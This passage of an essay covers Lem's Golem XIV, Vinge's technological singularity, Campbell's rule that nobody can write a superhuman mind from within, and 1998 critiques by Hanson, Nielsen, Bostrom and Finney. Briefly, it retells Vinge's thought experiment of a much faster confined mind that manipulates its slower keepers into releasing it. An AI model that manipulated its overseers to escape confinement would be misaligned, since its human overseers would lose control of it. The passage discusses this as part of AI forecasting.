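Lem also gave Golem no personality. In a statement on Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, he said that while writing the lecture he came to think a brain could exist without a person's character. Golem can imitate a character, but doing so constrains its mind. Lem therefore doesn't have to invent superhuman feelings, and he has an excuse when Golem sounds human.

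The rest of the book describes Golem from the outside. The Polish edition of *Golem XIV* has a second, invented title page that lists Indiana University Press as the publisher, 2047 as the year, a foreword by Irving T. Creve and an afterword by Richard Popp. These fictional scholars don't fully understand Golem, and their puzzlement persuades us of its intelligence in a way that its own words might not. In the introduction to *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem joked that introductions only announce what literature has to deliver. He takes this furthest with Honest Annie, the greatest mind in the story, for whom he never had to write a line.

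Because Lem wrote Golem's lectures, their striking claims about evolution go no further than what a well-read human could have said in 1973. Lem admitted that he shared many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humans, though Golem stated them more emphatically. He did not share its opinion that human emotions and the ethics of the Gospels are superfluous, so we can't treat the lectures simply as Lem's philosophy.

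### Where Lem stands on the four claims

| Claim | *Summa Technologiae* | *Golem XIV* |
|---|---|---|
| Change accelerates | yes, until science runs short of people | yes, while machines evolve on the network |
| Humans can't foresee what follows | they may not even understand it afterwards | no mind can foresee the level above its own |
| Machines improve machines | yes, more by breeding than by design | yes, but with gaps |
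| Humans lose their leading place | gradually, by taking good advice | in intelligence, but the machines leave them the earth |

Lem's limit on prediction is in one way stricter than Vinge's. We usually understand an unforeseen event once it has happened, but Lem thought people might live among the results of machine thought and never understand them. But he set no date, and nothing in the *Summa* happens suddenly. Karolina Owczarek, in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, reads *Golem XIV* as an example of the technological singularity and connects it with Good and Vinge. She dates Vinge's first use of the term to 1993, which is ten years too late. Her reading fits the machines' rapid evolution and their escape from human understanding. It fits the outcome less well, because in Vinge's account superhuman minds transform human affairs, whereas Golem mostly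 loses interest in them.

Other critics place humans at the centre of Lem's work. Majewski (2019), in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine*, treats the *Summa* as a project of "autoevolution", in which people take control of their own biological form. According to Zylinska, the American critic N. Katherine Hayles finds in Lem a conflict between a thinking mind and an underlying program that determines what it does. In humans, that program is their genes. Golem's builders tried to give it the same kind of program, but Golem freed itself.

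Lem's writing on this subject reached English readers late. Marc E. Heine's translation of *Imaginary Magnitude*, which includes both of Golem's lectures, came out in 1984, a year after Vinge's column in *Omni*. The first complete English translation of the *Summa*, by Zylinska, appeared in 2013.

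## Can an author write a mind greater than their own?

Lem gave Golem a voice but kept the greatest mind in his story silent. Vinge had run into the same difficulty a few years earlier, when he tried to write about a superhuman character. John W. Campbell, the most influential editor in American science fiction, told him that nobody could do it. Vinge came to see this as a small example of the limit on prediction.

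### The chimpanzee and the rejection letter

*The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (Barnes & Noble) reprints, with small additions, Vinge's introduction and afterword to "Bookworm, Run!" from a 1987 collection. In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He reasoned that memory is only the retrieval of information, so hardware might also extend the rest of human thought. He hoped he was the first person to write about this, but he was not. In his 2005 notes, he named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", from March 1962, as the earliest such story he knew.

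Vinge described the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first test the link. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the human hero for a later, "important" story. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story for *Analog*, which published it in March 1966.

The story takes place in 1984, in a maze of secret tunnels under northern Michigan. Norman Simmons is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with a computer hidden elsewhere in the maze, through a link that can pass through solid rock. To program that computer, the scientists connected it to the one that holds all the US government's records, and nobody disconnected it afterwards. Within six weeks Norman has copied nearly 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes. He learns that the penalty for reading such secrets is death, and sets out for Canada. On the way he works out that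 the Soviets have a serious spy network in the area that American intelligence has missed. Soldiers catch him only because his mind fails when he gets too far from his computer.

Pederson, the general in charge of the tunnels, wants to stop the project before anyone tries the link on a human. He argues that people can't outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are, and that one unstable person with this power could mean "the death or domestication of the entire human race". Then he learns that Soviet scientists have connected a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to use the method on himself, so he decides that America has to do it first. He realises that, unlike earlier inventions, this one brings "an increased capability for invention", and he expects the world to become unimaginably different.

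These last pages contain much of what Vinge argued in 1993, but the story ends before anyone has amplified a human.

Vinge never wrote the sequel. He recalled that he once tried "something similar" and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge did not quite say that Campbell rejected the sequel itself, though people sometimes tell it that way. We know the letter only from Vinge's quotation of its opening, published years after Campbell died in 1971. He didn't give the letter's date or describe the rejected story.

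The wording has also changed in retelling. In the version on *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a page on a personal website, Campbell adds that he couldn't write the story either. The page suggests that he may only have meant that Vinge couldn't sell it to him. We have too few words of the letter to rule this out, but Campbell had given other writers the same rule and explained it.

### What Campbell told other writers

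In 1939 the Canadian writer A. E. van Vogt proposed a novel told from the point of view of a superman. Campbell replied that it was impossible, according to the critic Alexei Panshin in *Man Beyond Man*. About twenty-five years later, Campbell recalled his objection in a letter to the writer E. E. "Doc" Smith: "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint -- unless you're a superman." He added that van Vogt had proved him completely wrong.

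The novel was *Slan*, which Campbell serialised in 1940. Its hero, Jommy Cross, is a telepath from a hunted race, but at the start he is nine and knows little about his own kind. Campbell turned van Vogt's solution into advice for another writer, Clifford Simak. He wrote that a superhuman can't be fully portrayed, but has to grow up, and on the way is first less capable than an ordinary adult and then equal to one. If readers come to trust him during those stages, they will go on trusting him when they can no longer understand him.

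Campbell praised van Vogt for writing such a story in a letter to Smith from about 1964 or 1965, and he may have told Vinge at around the same time that nobody could write one. The two statements are compatible if Vinge's character was an adult, because van Vogt had shown only that an author could write a superman's childhood, before the superhuman mind was fully developed.

Vinge concluded from the rejection that authors should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that a senile superman would work too, as in an episode of the television comedy *Quark*.

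Norman already fits this advice. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, prefers adventure stories to homework and is still learning algebra. Vinge gave him a superhuman memory but not superhuman judgement. When Norman deduces that the spy network exists, Vinge gives some of his reasons, such as that the new Soviet leaders are too clever to be doing so badly, and presents the rest as a hunch. A reviewer for The Alexandrian takes the story to mean that a truly superhuman intellect would be incomprehensible. That fits Pederson's speech and the ending, but Norman himself is easy to understand.

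Panshin argues that before *Slan*, writers assumed that a superman's thoughts and values must be beyond ordinary people, and treated this as proof of his superiority. If we define a superman that way, Campbell's rule is true by definition and doesn't tell us whether any real mind would be like that. Van Vogt thought of superiority as a matter of degree. If so, an author might manage to write a character somewhat cleverer than themselves and find the work harder as the gap grows.

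### The argument in premises

Campbell's rule depends on an argument that he left mostly unstated:

1. To write a character's thoughts from within, an author must be able to think them.
2. A mind greater than human has some thoughts that no human can think.
3. So no human author can write those thoughts from within.

The conclusion follows, but "able to think them" could mean that an author must find the thoughts unaided, or only that the author must be able to follow them once someone else has found them. Only the second is necessary, because a novelist who could never have discovered Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number can still give it to a character. Readers must be able to follow the thoughts too, which is a good reason to accept Campbell's "Neither can anyone else". A superhuman author could write down a superhuman's thoughts, but human readers would not understand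 them.

Authors can therefore write characters who think much faster than they do. Suppose a general in a novel comes up with a plan in ten seconds that took the author 2,000 hours, about a working year. The author had 720,000 times as long, so the general seems superhuman without having any thought the author couldn't have had.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge used a fast mind of this kind to argue that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" for the masters that would also lead to the prisoner's release. Readers can imagine being this prisoner because the prisoner has a human mind, only faster.

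Authors can also start from the answer. An author with no talent for factoring can multiply the primes 7,919 and 104,729 on a calculator, then write a character who glances at the product, 829,348,951, and names both factors. Detective writers similarly decide who did it and then plant the clues. But this works only if someone knows the answer, so an author can write that a character has found a cure for ageing but can't say what the cure is.

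| What the character does | How an author can write it |
|---|---|
| Thinks as people do, but faster | Spend months on what takes the character seconds |
| Finds answers that people can follow but rarely find | Start from the answer, or borrow it from someone who found it |
| Thinks in ways that no human can follow | Show only the results |

An author also decides whether a plan works. A plan that would fail in life can succeed in a novel because the author makes a guard look the other way. A fictional superhuman's victories are therefore very weak evidence of what a real superhuman mind could do.

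The second premise is harder to assess. The best support for it is Vinge's comparison with dogs, which would probably not arrive at human ideas however long they thought. Humans may be different because we can write things down and check a long argument one step at a time, but we can check every step without understanding the whole. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians understood the method, but nobody could keep all the cases in mind. If a superhuman mind could think about thousands of cases at once, as easily as we think about three, an author could describe the ability but not reproduce the thought. The premise is therefore plausible, although nobody has an example of a thought that humans could not follow even in principle.

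### Genius from the outside

The oldest solution is to have someone ordinary tell the story. The narrator of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is a journalist whom John, the young superman, calls Fido. Panshin compares such narrators to an adoring cocker spaniel looking up at its master. Stapledon can report what John does, such as making a fortune and founding an island colony of people like himself, but the narrator admits that he doesn't understand John's highest aims. We get a convincing impression of a greater mind, though mostly from its effects and the narrator's confusion.

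In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth moves out of a field that has slowed nerve cells for millions of years, and every person and animal becomes much more intelligent. Anderson gives a few clipped words of the new humans' conversation and spells out the rest, as if he were translating. He also follows Archie Brock, a farmhand whose intelligence was well below average before the change and rises to a level readers can easily relate to. Anderson continues to follow Brock after the most intelligent people leave the planet.

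Daniel Keyes chose a riskier method in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), because Charlie Gordon tells the story himself. Surgeons hope to triple Charlie's IQ, from 68 to 204, and Keyes shows the change through Charlie's writing. His spelling and grammar improve, then he finds his doctors' knowledge narrow, and finally he loses his new abilities. At his peak Charlie does original science, but Keyes gives only the result, that the more intelligence is artificially increased, the faster it declines. Readers can understand this without seeing the research behind it.

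Keyes's hero Charlie passes through the reader's level of intelligence as he rises and again as he declines, so readers trust him in between, when he is smarter than they are. This is close to what Campbell had advised Simak to do. In 1968 the critic Algis Budrys compared Norman with Charlie. Norman is easier to write, because only his memory far exceeds ours.

Van Vogt systematically left things out of his fiction. He said each paragraph had a gap that readers had to fill from the creative part of their own brains. This can make a character seem deeper than anything the author could write, but readers are still filling the gap with their own ideas.

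### Predicting the win without the moves

A chess program shows that we can predict what a stronger mind will achieve without knowing how. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a lead of 400 points the expected score is 0.91, and with 800 it is 0.99. A spectator who has never learned how the pieces move can use this formula to predict the winner.

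The same spectator can't predict the program's moves. A grandmaster couldn't either, because anyone who always knew what the program would play could play just as well. Yudkowsky has used this example to turn Campbell's rule into a claim about prediction, which he calls Vingean uncertainty. When a mind is more able than ours, we become less certain of what it will do but more certain that it will achieve its goals.

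We can easily predict that a strong chess program will win because we know it is designed to win. If someone secretly set it to lose, it would be just as strong, but we would predict the wrong winner. The rules also limit it to legal moves, and we know its strength from thousands of earlier games. By contrast, the first superhuman mind might pursue aims that nobody had understood correctly, could find options that no one had listed, and would have no earlier results.

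The prisoner in Vinge's locked house is a partial exception, since no list of rules covers the ways to escape from a house. Vinge still predicted that the prisoner would get out. He didn't need to know what the helpful advice would be, because he assumed that the prisoner wanted to be free. Being a million times faster would make no difference if the prisoner were content to stay.

### How "True Names" stays within the limit

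Vinge still wrote about unusual minds after Campbell's letter. According to SF Encyclopedia, Tatja Grimm, the heroine of an early novel, is a misfit on her planet because of her "unprecedented Intelligence". His novella "True Names" (1981), in which humans briefly become superhuman, came closest to the story he had postponed.

Its hero, Roger Pollack, belongs to a group of hackers who enter the world's computer network through electrodes on their heads. They experience it as a fantasy landscape called the Other Plane, where programs look like spells and a secure system may look like a castle. Government agents discover Pollack's real name and force him to investigate the Mailman, an unidentified figure who seems to be taking control of the network. Salon (1999) described the plot as a battle between humans and a malign artificial intelligence for control of the network.

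To win, Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, take over more and more of the world's computers and use them to extend their minds. They can see through satellites, listen to telephone calls and follow a vast number of events at once. Vinge describes this from Pollack's point of view, so he does take the reader inside an amplified mind.

There, however, Vinge mostly shows how much Pollack can perceive and control. Readers can imagine this by multiplying something they know, such as watching one screen. Vinge describes few thoughts that an ordinary person could not have had. The motives also stay human. Pollack and Erythrina are afraid, trust each other and are tempted to keep their power, though they give most of it up after beating the Mailman. In the essay's terms, Vinge wrote a mind with far greater reach and speed but only hinted at strong superhumanity.

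The Other Plane helps Vinge portray minds greater than his own. SciFi Mind's *True Names by Vernor Vinge* praises him for laying a fantasy adventure over real computers, and suggests that no earlier science fiction had combined the two levels in quite this way. The hackers, like readers, need the images because they can picture a moat but not billions of signals moving between machines. Vinge can therefore show the battle as magic and leave out most of the technical reasoning without seeming to avoid it.

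Vinge keeps the other great mind in "True Names" offstage, so he never has to write its thoughts. The Mailman, the most dangerous mind in the story, communicates mainly through typed messages that arrive after long delays, and the hackers guess wrongly about who he is. At the end Erythrina explains that the Mailman was a government security program that its makers had abandoned and that had grown on its own. It thought more slowly than people do, too slowly to pass for a person in live conversation. Vinge cited the story in the 1993 essay when he raised the possibility that modest hardware might support a mind as good as ours if it could think slowly.

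Outside the network, Erythrina is Debby Charteris, an elderly woman. She has begun to build a copy of her personality in the network, which she hopes will survive her and grow as computers improve. The copy would be permanently superhuman, but the story ends while she is still a woman talking to Pollack in her flat. "Bookworm, Run!" stops at nearly the same point. A second reviewer, in a passage at The Alexandrian, describes Vinge as going about as far into the incomprehensible as a writer can, then pulling back to a human drama. That is an accurate account of the story's structure, though most of what Vinge shows before pulling back is large rather than incomprehensible. In *Marooned in Realtime*, five years later, he kept the singularity itself offstage.

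### From writing to forecasting

In his 1987 afterword to "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge moved from the writer's problem to a claim about history. He recalled that he had extended a technology in a straightforward way and found himself over an abyss. He wrote that when people create minds greater than their own, extrapolation will break down and the world will "pass beyond our understanding". In 1993, he similarly wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they kept finding that it would arrive soon.

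Vinge told Salon about another difficulty, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the early 1960s he could think of ideas that took twenty or thirty years to come true, but by 1999 he found it hard to keep up. When technology advances quickly, a writer's inventions can be on sale before the book is published, even if they are easy to understand.

The limit on prediction follows from Campbell's rule only if we also assume that the future depends on thoughts we can't think, in ways we can't know without thinking them. Vinge supported this assumption by writing that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

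The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Twain knew nothing of electronics, so he could not have written down an engineer's reasoning about a television set, but he could still foresee the device because he knew what telephones did and what people might want next. A dog can also make some predictions about things it doesn't understand, such as learning that its owner comes home at six without knowing what an office is. But it can't predict something for which it has no concept, such as a broadcast. If superhuman minds are to us as we are to dogs, we might correctly predict some of their effects on us and completely miss what they care about most.

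*YouCannotWriteThatStory* compares Campbell's rule to the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 question about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel argued that even full knowledge of a bat's brain would not tell us how the world seems to the bat. So an author can't really write a bat from within, though bats are less intelligent than authors. Yet biologists can predict quite well where bats will roost and when they will come out to hunt. A mind's behaviour is not unpredictable just because we can't share its point of view.

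In "Bookworm, Run!", Dunbar, the mathematician on the project, makes a good prediction of this sort early in the chase. He tells Pederson that Norman will become confused about fifteen miles from his computer, because the signals will take too long. The physics is doubtful, since light covers fifteen miles in about 80 millionths of a second, less than a tenth of the time a neuron takes to fire. But the reasoning is sound, because a hardware limit applies however clever the mind is, and Dunbar turns out to be right. Pederson thinks that with more time, Norman would have worked out the limit and found a way round it. A prediction based on the speed of light is safer than one based on a cable, which a clever mind could replace.

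A novel also requires more detail than a forecast. A novelist has to write the scenes, including the actual plan and words, whereas a forecaster can stop at "the program will win". A story may therefore be impossible to write even when anyone could predict its ending. Vinge made general predictions about what lay beyond the wall. He expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and thought that parts of a self might be copied and merged.

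Campbell's rule gives us a reason to distrust detailed forecasts. If someone describes exactly how a superhuman mind would cure a disease or defeat an army, a human thought of that plan, and the real mind would probably find a better one. General forecasts are less exposed to this problem, but they usually depend on knowing what the mind wants. Some different aims would lead to similar behaviour, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. But a very capable mind that wanted to preserve the Earth's forests would produce a quite different planet from one that wanted to replace them with computers. Even if we were certain that each would succeed, we would not know which one we were going to get.

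In his 2005 notes, Vinge wrote only that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The argument about authors supports this milder claim much better than the claim that we can't predict anything beyond the singularity. We can still say from physics that no superhuman mind will get a ship to another star in an afternoon, but we can't say whether it would want to send one or whether people would be on board.

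## Vinge's singularity of 1982 and 1983

Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human minds in 1982, and the word first appeared in print with that meaning in his *Omni* column of January 1983. He had previously encountered the limit on prediction mostly as a writer's problem, through Campbell's refusal, but in the column he presented it as a fact about human history.

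### The panel in Pittsburgh

In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He realised that if people ever produced an intelligence equal to a human's, things would be very different very soon. Since "the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He said he first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel.

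Vinge told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that the panel was part of AAAI-82, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1982 conference, held on the Carnegie Mellon campus in Pittsburgh. He didn't name the other panellists in either interview. In a 2008 conversation published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he recalled first meeting Hans Moravec at the conference, but did not say that Moravec was on the panel. These accounts agree, but all are Vinge's own, and he gave the earliest nineteen years after the event. The printed record is firmer, as the dictionary has an example from *Omni*, its earliest, though its editors still invite readers to find an older one.

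The reason Vinge remembered giving on the panel is weaker than the one he printed. Most people already live among inventions that other people made with ordinary human minds. If the future were unknowable whenever somebody else did the inventing, it would always have been unknowable to nearly everyone. Vinge's argument also requires the new inventors to be beyond our understanding.

Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity." He said that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and "I intend to ride that curve." This fits his plan for moving human minds into computers. In his view, the singularity exists only for people who stay as they are. By 2008 Vinge accepted much of this, and said that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became more intelligent along the way. But Moravec's objection is that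 people would understand the change once they reached it, which leaves open how much of it they could forecast in 1982.

In an email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge mentioned another objection from AAAI-82. Someone in the audience thought that one version of the singularity, in which human society and its machines form a single greater organism, had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan argued similarly in the same discussion. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and pointed out that a chief executive makes decisions based on more preparatory work than any one mind could do.

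If such organisations count as superhuman, people have long lived with superhuman intelligence and can still predict some of what it does. But people do a company's reasoning and communicate it in human language, so somebody can follow each piece even if nobody can follow the whole. The same would not be true of a machine that reasoned in a different way.

### Five sentences in Omni

The column, called "First Word", appeared on page 10 and was about 900 words long. Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, published a scan of the page made by Josh Calder. The heart of the argument is five sentences, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. In paraphrase:

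1. People will soon create intelligences greater than their own.
2. Human history will then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world will pass far beyond human understanding.
3. This prospect already haunts a number of science-fiction writers.
4. It prevents them from extrapolating realistically to an interstellar future.
5. To set a story more than a century ahead, they need a nuclear war in between, so that the world stays intelligible.

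Vinge does not define "soon", but he presumably expected minds greater than ours before about 2083, since the last sentence implies that stories set later need a war to hold technology back.

Vinge here attributes the limit on prediction to minds greater than ours, whereas von Neumann seems to have thought ordinary progress could be enough. Vinge doesn't require machines to design other machines, or people to lose their leading place. The arrival of one superhuman mind that designed no successor and worked quietly for its makers would still count as a singularity if people could not understand what it was doing.

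The word soon acquired a different meaning. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in *Analog*, a character describes Singularity as a time when change is so fast that trying to keep up will overwhelm people. This is a claim about speed, and it could come true without minds greater than ours. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people.

### The horizon and the centre of a black hole

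A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that nothing inside it can get out, including light. Its boundary is the event horizon. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, the horizon's radius is

r_s = 2GM/c²

where M is the mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this is about 3 kilometres. There is no surface at the horizon. A traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, but could never send a message back.

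The singularity is at the centre. One standard measure of how sharply space-time curves at a distance r from the centre is

K = 12·r_s²/r⁶

At the horizon, where r = r_s, K equals 12/r_s⁴, which is finite and smaller for larger black holes. As r approaches zero, K grows without limit. Most physicists think this infinity shows that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, no longer applies there and that they need a better theory.

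In 1983 Vinge compared his event to the singularity itself, "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He later leaned towards the event horizon as the comparison. In his 1998 replies to critics, he wrote that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had meant, and in 2008 he told Orban that he probably favored the event horizon more strongly than most people.

Vinge's original comparison, to the centre of a black hole, describes a limit on prediction better than his later one, to the event horizon. Nobody outside the horizon can observe what happens inside, but physicists can still calculate it. General relativity implies that a traveller who fell into a black hole of four million solar masses, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of our galaxy, would have at most about a minute between crossing the horizon and reaching the singularity. A forecast is also a calculation,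 made without observing the future, so a limit on prediction requires a place where the theory itself fails, which in a black hole is the centre.

A black hole's singularity is in one respect a poor match for Vinge's claim. In general relativity a traveller's history ends at the singularity, whereas Vinge expected history to continue under minds we could not follow. A horizon does have another side, and what happens at the horizon depends on the observer, as in Moravec's objection. The usual equations for a black hole seem to give an infinite value at the horizon, but only because they use a distant observer's coordinates. For the falling traveller, nothing there is infinite. Vinge's claim combines the far side of a horizon with the breakdown of theory at a singularity, and no single part of a black hole has both.

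The mathematical sense of "singularity" is broader than the physical one, since nothing has to become infinite. Vinge wanted the broader sense, a place where "a smooth simple model fails", as he put it in 1998. But his comparison to a black hole encouraged a misunderstanding, because a black hole is the best-known example of a singularity where something does become infinite. He later called this probably the greatest weakness of the name, and liked the critic Peter McCluskey's proposed alternative, "the transcendence".

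The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected in 1998 that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular. For example, growth that follows dx/dt = k·x² runs to infinity, but subtracting a term for resistance gives

dx/dt = k·x² − c·x³

where c is now a small positive constant. Growth then stops at x = k/c. With k = 0.02 and c = 0.0002, a quantity that starts at 1 approaches 100 and never passes it. This is a good objection to growth curves such as von Foerster's. Vinge answered that his version did not imply that anything became infinite. If human ability were 1 on this scale, minds that levelled off at 100 would still be far beyond ours.

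### Why a writer would want a nuclear war

In the quoted passage, Vinge takes his evidence from science fiction. He explained the difficulty to Blaschke using his own work as an example. He liked both realistic stories about technology and stories on the grand scale of Olaf Stapledon's. But interstellar empires now seemed likely to arise only after humans had been surpassed, and neither he nor his readers were "post-human".

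The argument depends on the order in which inventions arrive. If starships came a century before greater minds, a writer could plausibly describe an interstellar civilisation of ordinary people. Vinge assumed that greater minds would come first. That assumption is itself a forecast, though a plausible one, since the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away and computers were improving much faster than rockets.

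A nuclear war solves the writer's problem by setting technology back. Suppose greater minds would otherwise arrive in 2025. If a war in 2000 returned the world to the technology of 1850, and progress then resumed at its old pace, people in 2100 would have the technology of 1950. The war lets the writer choose a level of technology that readers already know, but it doesn't make the real future any easier to forecast.

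Writers have found gentler solutions. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far technology can advance. SF Encyclopedia describes two solutions by the British novelist Charles Stross. In *Singularity Sky* (2003), the singularity happened well before the story begins. In *Accelerando* (2005), characters who remain essentially human witness it from outside. Vinge said in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that about half of modern interstellar adventures had superhuman minds in the background.

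Vinge thought that most people who consider technical progress run into this problem independently. If so, their agreement is some evidence, because they are less likely to have all copied one person's mistake. But science-fiction writers also read one another, and unlike forecasters, they need characters that readers can understand. The difficulty shows that the genre's old futures had left out the effects of machine intelligence, but careful people might still have been able to forecast some of those effects.

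### What the essay of 1993 added

Vinge's 1993 essay was much longer than the five sentences from *Omni*. It replaced "soon" with a range of dates and added the four routes, the distinction between faster and better minds, reasons why the event might never happen, the argument against bans, proposals for amplifying human intelligence and the survey of forerunners.

Most of this concerns whether and how greater-than-human minds will arise. Vinge still relied mainly on comparisons with animals to support the claim that people can't foresee what happens after that.

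In 1998 Vinge also suggested how people could tell whether they were approaching the singularity. If programmers kept writing software whose behaviour they fully determined, he would bet on his half-joking law and expect progress to stall. If the most powerful systems came instead from non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was likely. He speculated that, in that case, animal terms might be the best way to describe those systems within ten or fifteen years.

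This forecast was fairly accurate. Engineers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, although this approach became dominant somewhat later than his dates suggest. The forecast's accuracy supports his view of how greater minds might arise, but it doesn't show whether their actions would be unpredictable.

### Hanson's critics and the opaque wall

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a stricter examination of Vinge's concept than it had received. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment in 1998, and 13 did. He also asked Good, Minsky, Moravec and Stent, but none of them was among the 13.

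Vinge noticed that these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, most sceptics had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human.

The physicist Michael Nielsen began by considering what "unpredictable" means. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. A future is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another.

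We can measure uncertainty about the future in bits. If there are eight possible futures and all are equally likely, our uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If one has a probability of 93% and the other seven have 1% each, it is about 0.56 bits. Our uncertainty must be the full 3 bits if nobody can predict anything after the singularity, but it only has to rise, say from 0.56 bits to 2, for the future to be harder to predict than before. If physics rules out four of the eight futures, our uncertainty can't be more than 2 bits, however clever the minds in charge are.

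Nielsen gave examples of such limits. If special relativity is right, a machine that could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever build one. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover limits on future machines without knowing how those machines will work. Nielsen conceded that such limits may be less interesting than the fate of political and economic institutions, and he was not sure how much anyone could say about that.

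Vinge had suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. But he later agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

The list of eight futures assumes that one of them will happen. A forecaster can assign probabilities to every future anyone has thought of and still miss the one that occurs. This supports Vinge and is the best remaining argument for a strong limit on prediction. It doesn't make forecasting useless, though, because some of the listed futures would still be impossible.

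### Competition, goals and insects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that if several superhuman agents competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, as we do for companies whose managers we have never met. He also expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

This prediction bears on the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Vinge told Blaschke that Fermi's paradox and the singularity were almost "the dual of each other", one a mystery about distant space and the other about the near future. Bostrom disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that advanced civilisations might exist but be too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom was right about the expanding spheres, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is some evidence that few in our part of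 the universe have produced superintelligence. Vinge wrote in 1998 that self-destruction would explain this lack better than the singularity would, so it gives little support to his idea.

Bostrom's main argument was about the goals of the first superhuman minds. People will create these minds or become them, so people should be able to influence what the minds value. The minds would have great power to make the world match their values, so someone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world was heading, even without knowing how it would get there. Bostrom proposed that there might be fairly few plausible values and that each would lead to its own final state.

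He allowed that the creators might make a serious mistake and give the machine values they didn't intend, which was Wiener's worry about the bottle factory. He also allowed that even when the goal is known, it can be hard to picture the result. If a machine's goal were the greatest possible amount of pleasure in the universe, nobody today could say what arrangement of matter would produce it. Several minds with conflicting goals might also settle on something that none of them wanted. Goals narrow the possibilities most when one mind is dominant and its makers have specified its purpose correctly, and nobody can assume either in advance.

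Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, questioned the comparison with animals. People often say that we could no more understand superhumans than insects can understand us. But insects don't understand anything in the human sense, so Finney asked whether they could predict humans in the limited way they predict the rest of their world. They often can. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is usually wise, and lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. He concluded that we might similarly predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter most to us.

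His examples are only partly reassuring. Insects acquired these habits through natural selection, as those with worse habits died over many generations. Humans facing the first superhuman minds would have no such history. A cockroach's instincts also fail when people invent a new poison.

Hanson rejected the idea that minds form a ladder, each incomprehensible to those below it. He argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they also have language and a growing science of how minds work. Once a mind has crossed that threshold, he thought, it can understand the general nature of more capable minds, though perhaps slowly. He saw "a fog of possibilities" ahead instead of a wall, and asked Vinge to correct fans who used the word "unknowable" to end discussion.

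Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition, and that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that a superhuman's conscious part might be no greater than a human's, while its unconscious parts coordinated vast amounts of information. We would experience it as a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might understand what it wanted without knowing how it reached its conclusions, as is already the case with a chess grandmaster who sees the right move at a glance.

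### How much of the claim was left

By the end, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to that wording and turned to the timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might eventually become very strange, but Vinge expected this within decades, followed by very rapid change.

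To explain why he expected a fast transition, Vinge mostly drew an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast transition through networks of many small devices, and the second most likely was no singularity at all. Hanson gave up nine days after raising the question of timing, with the words "O.K. Uncle." He complained that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes when superhumans arrive, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast the changes would come.

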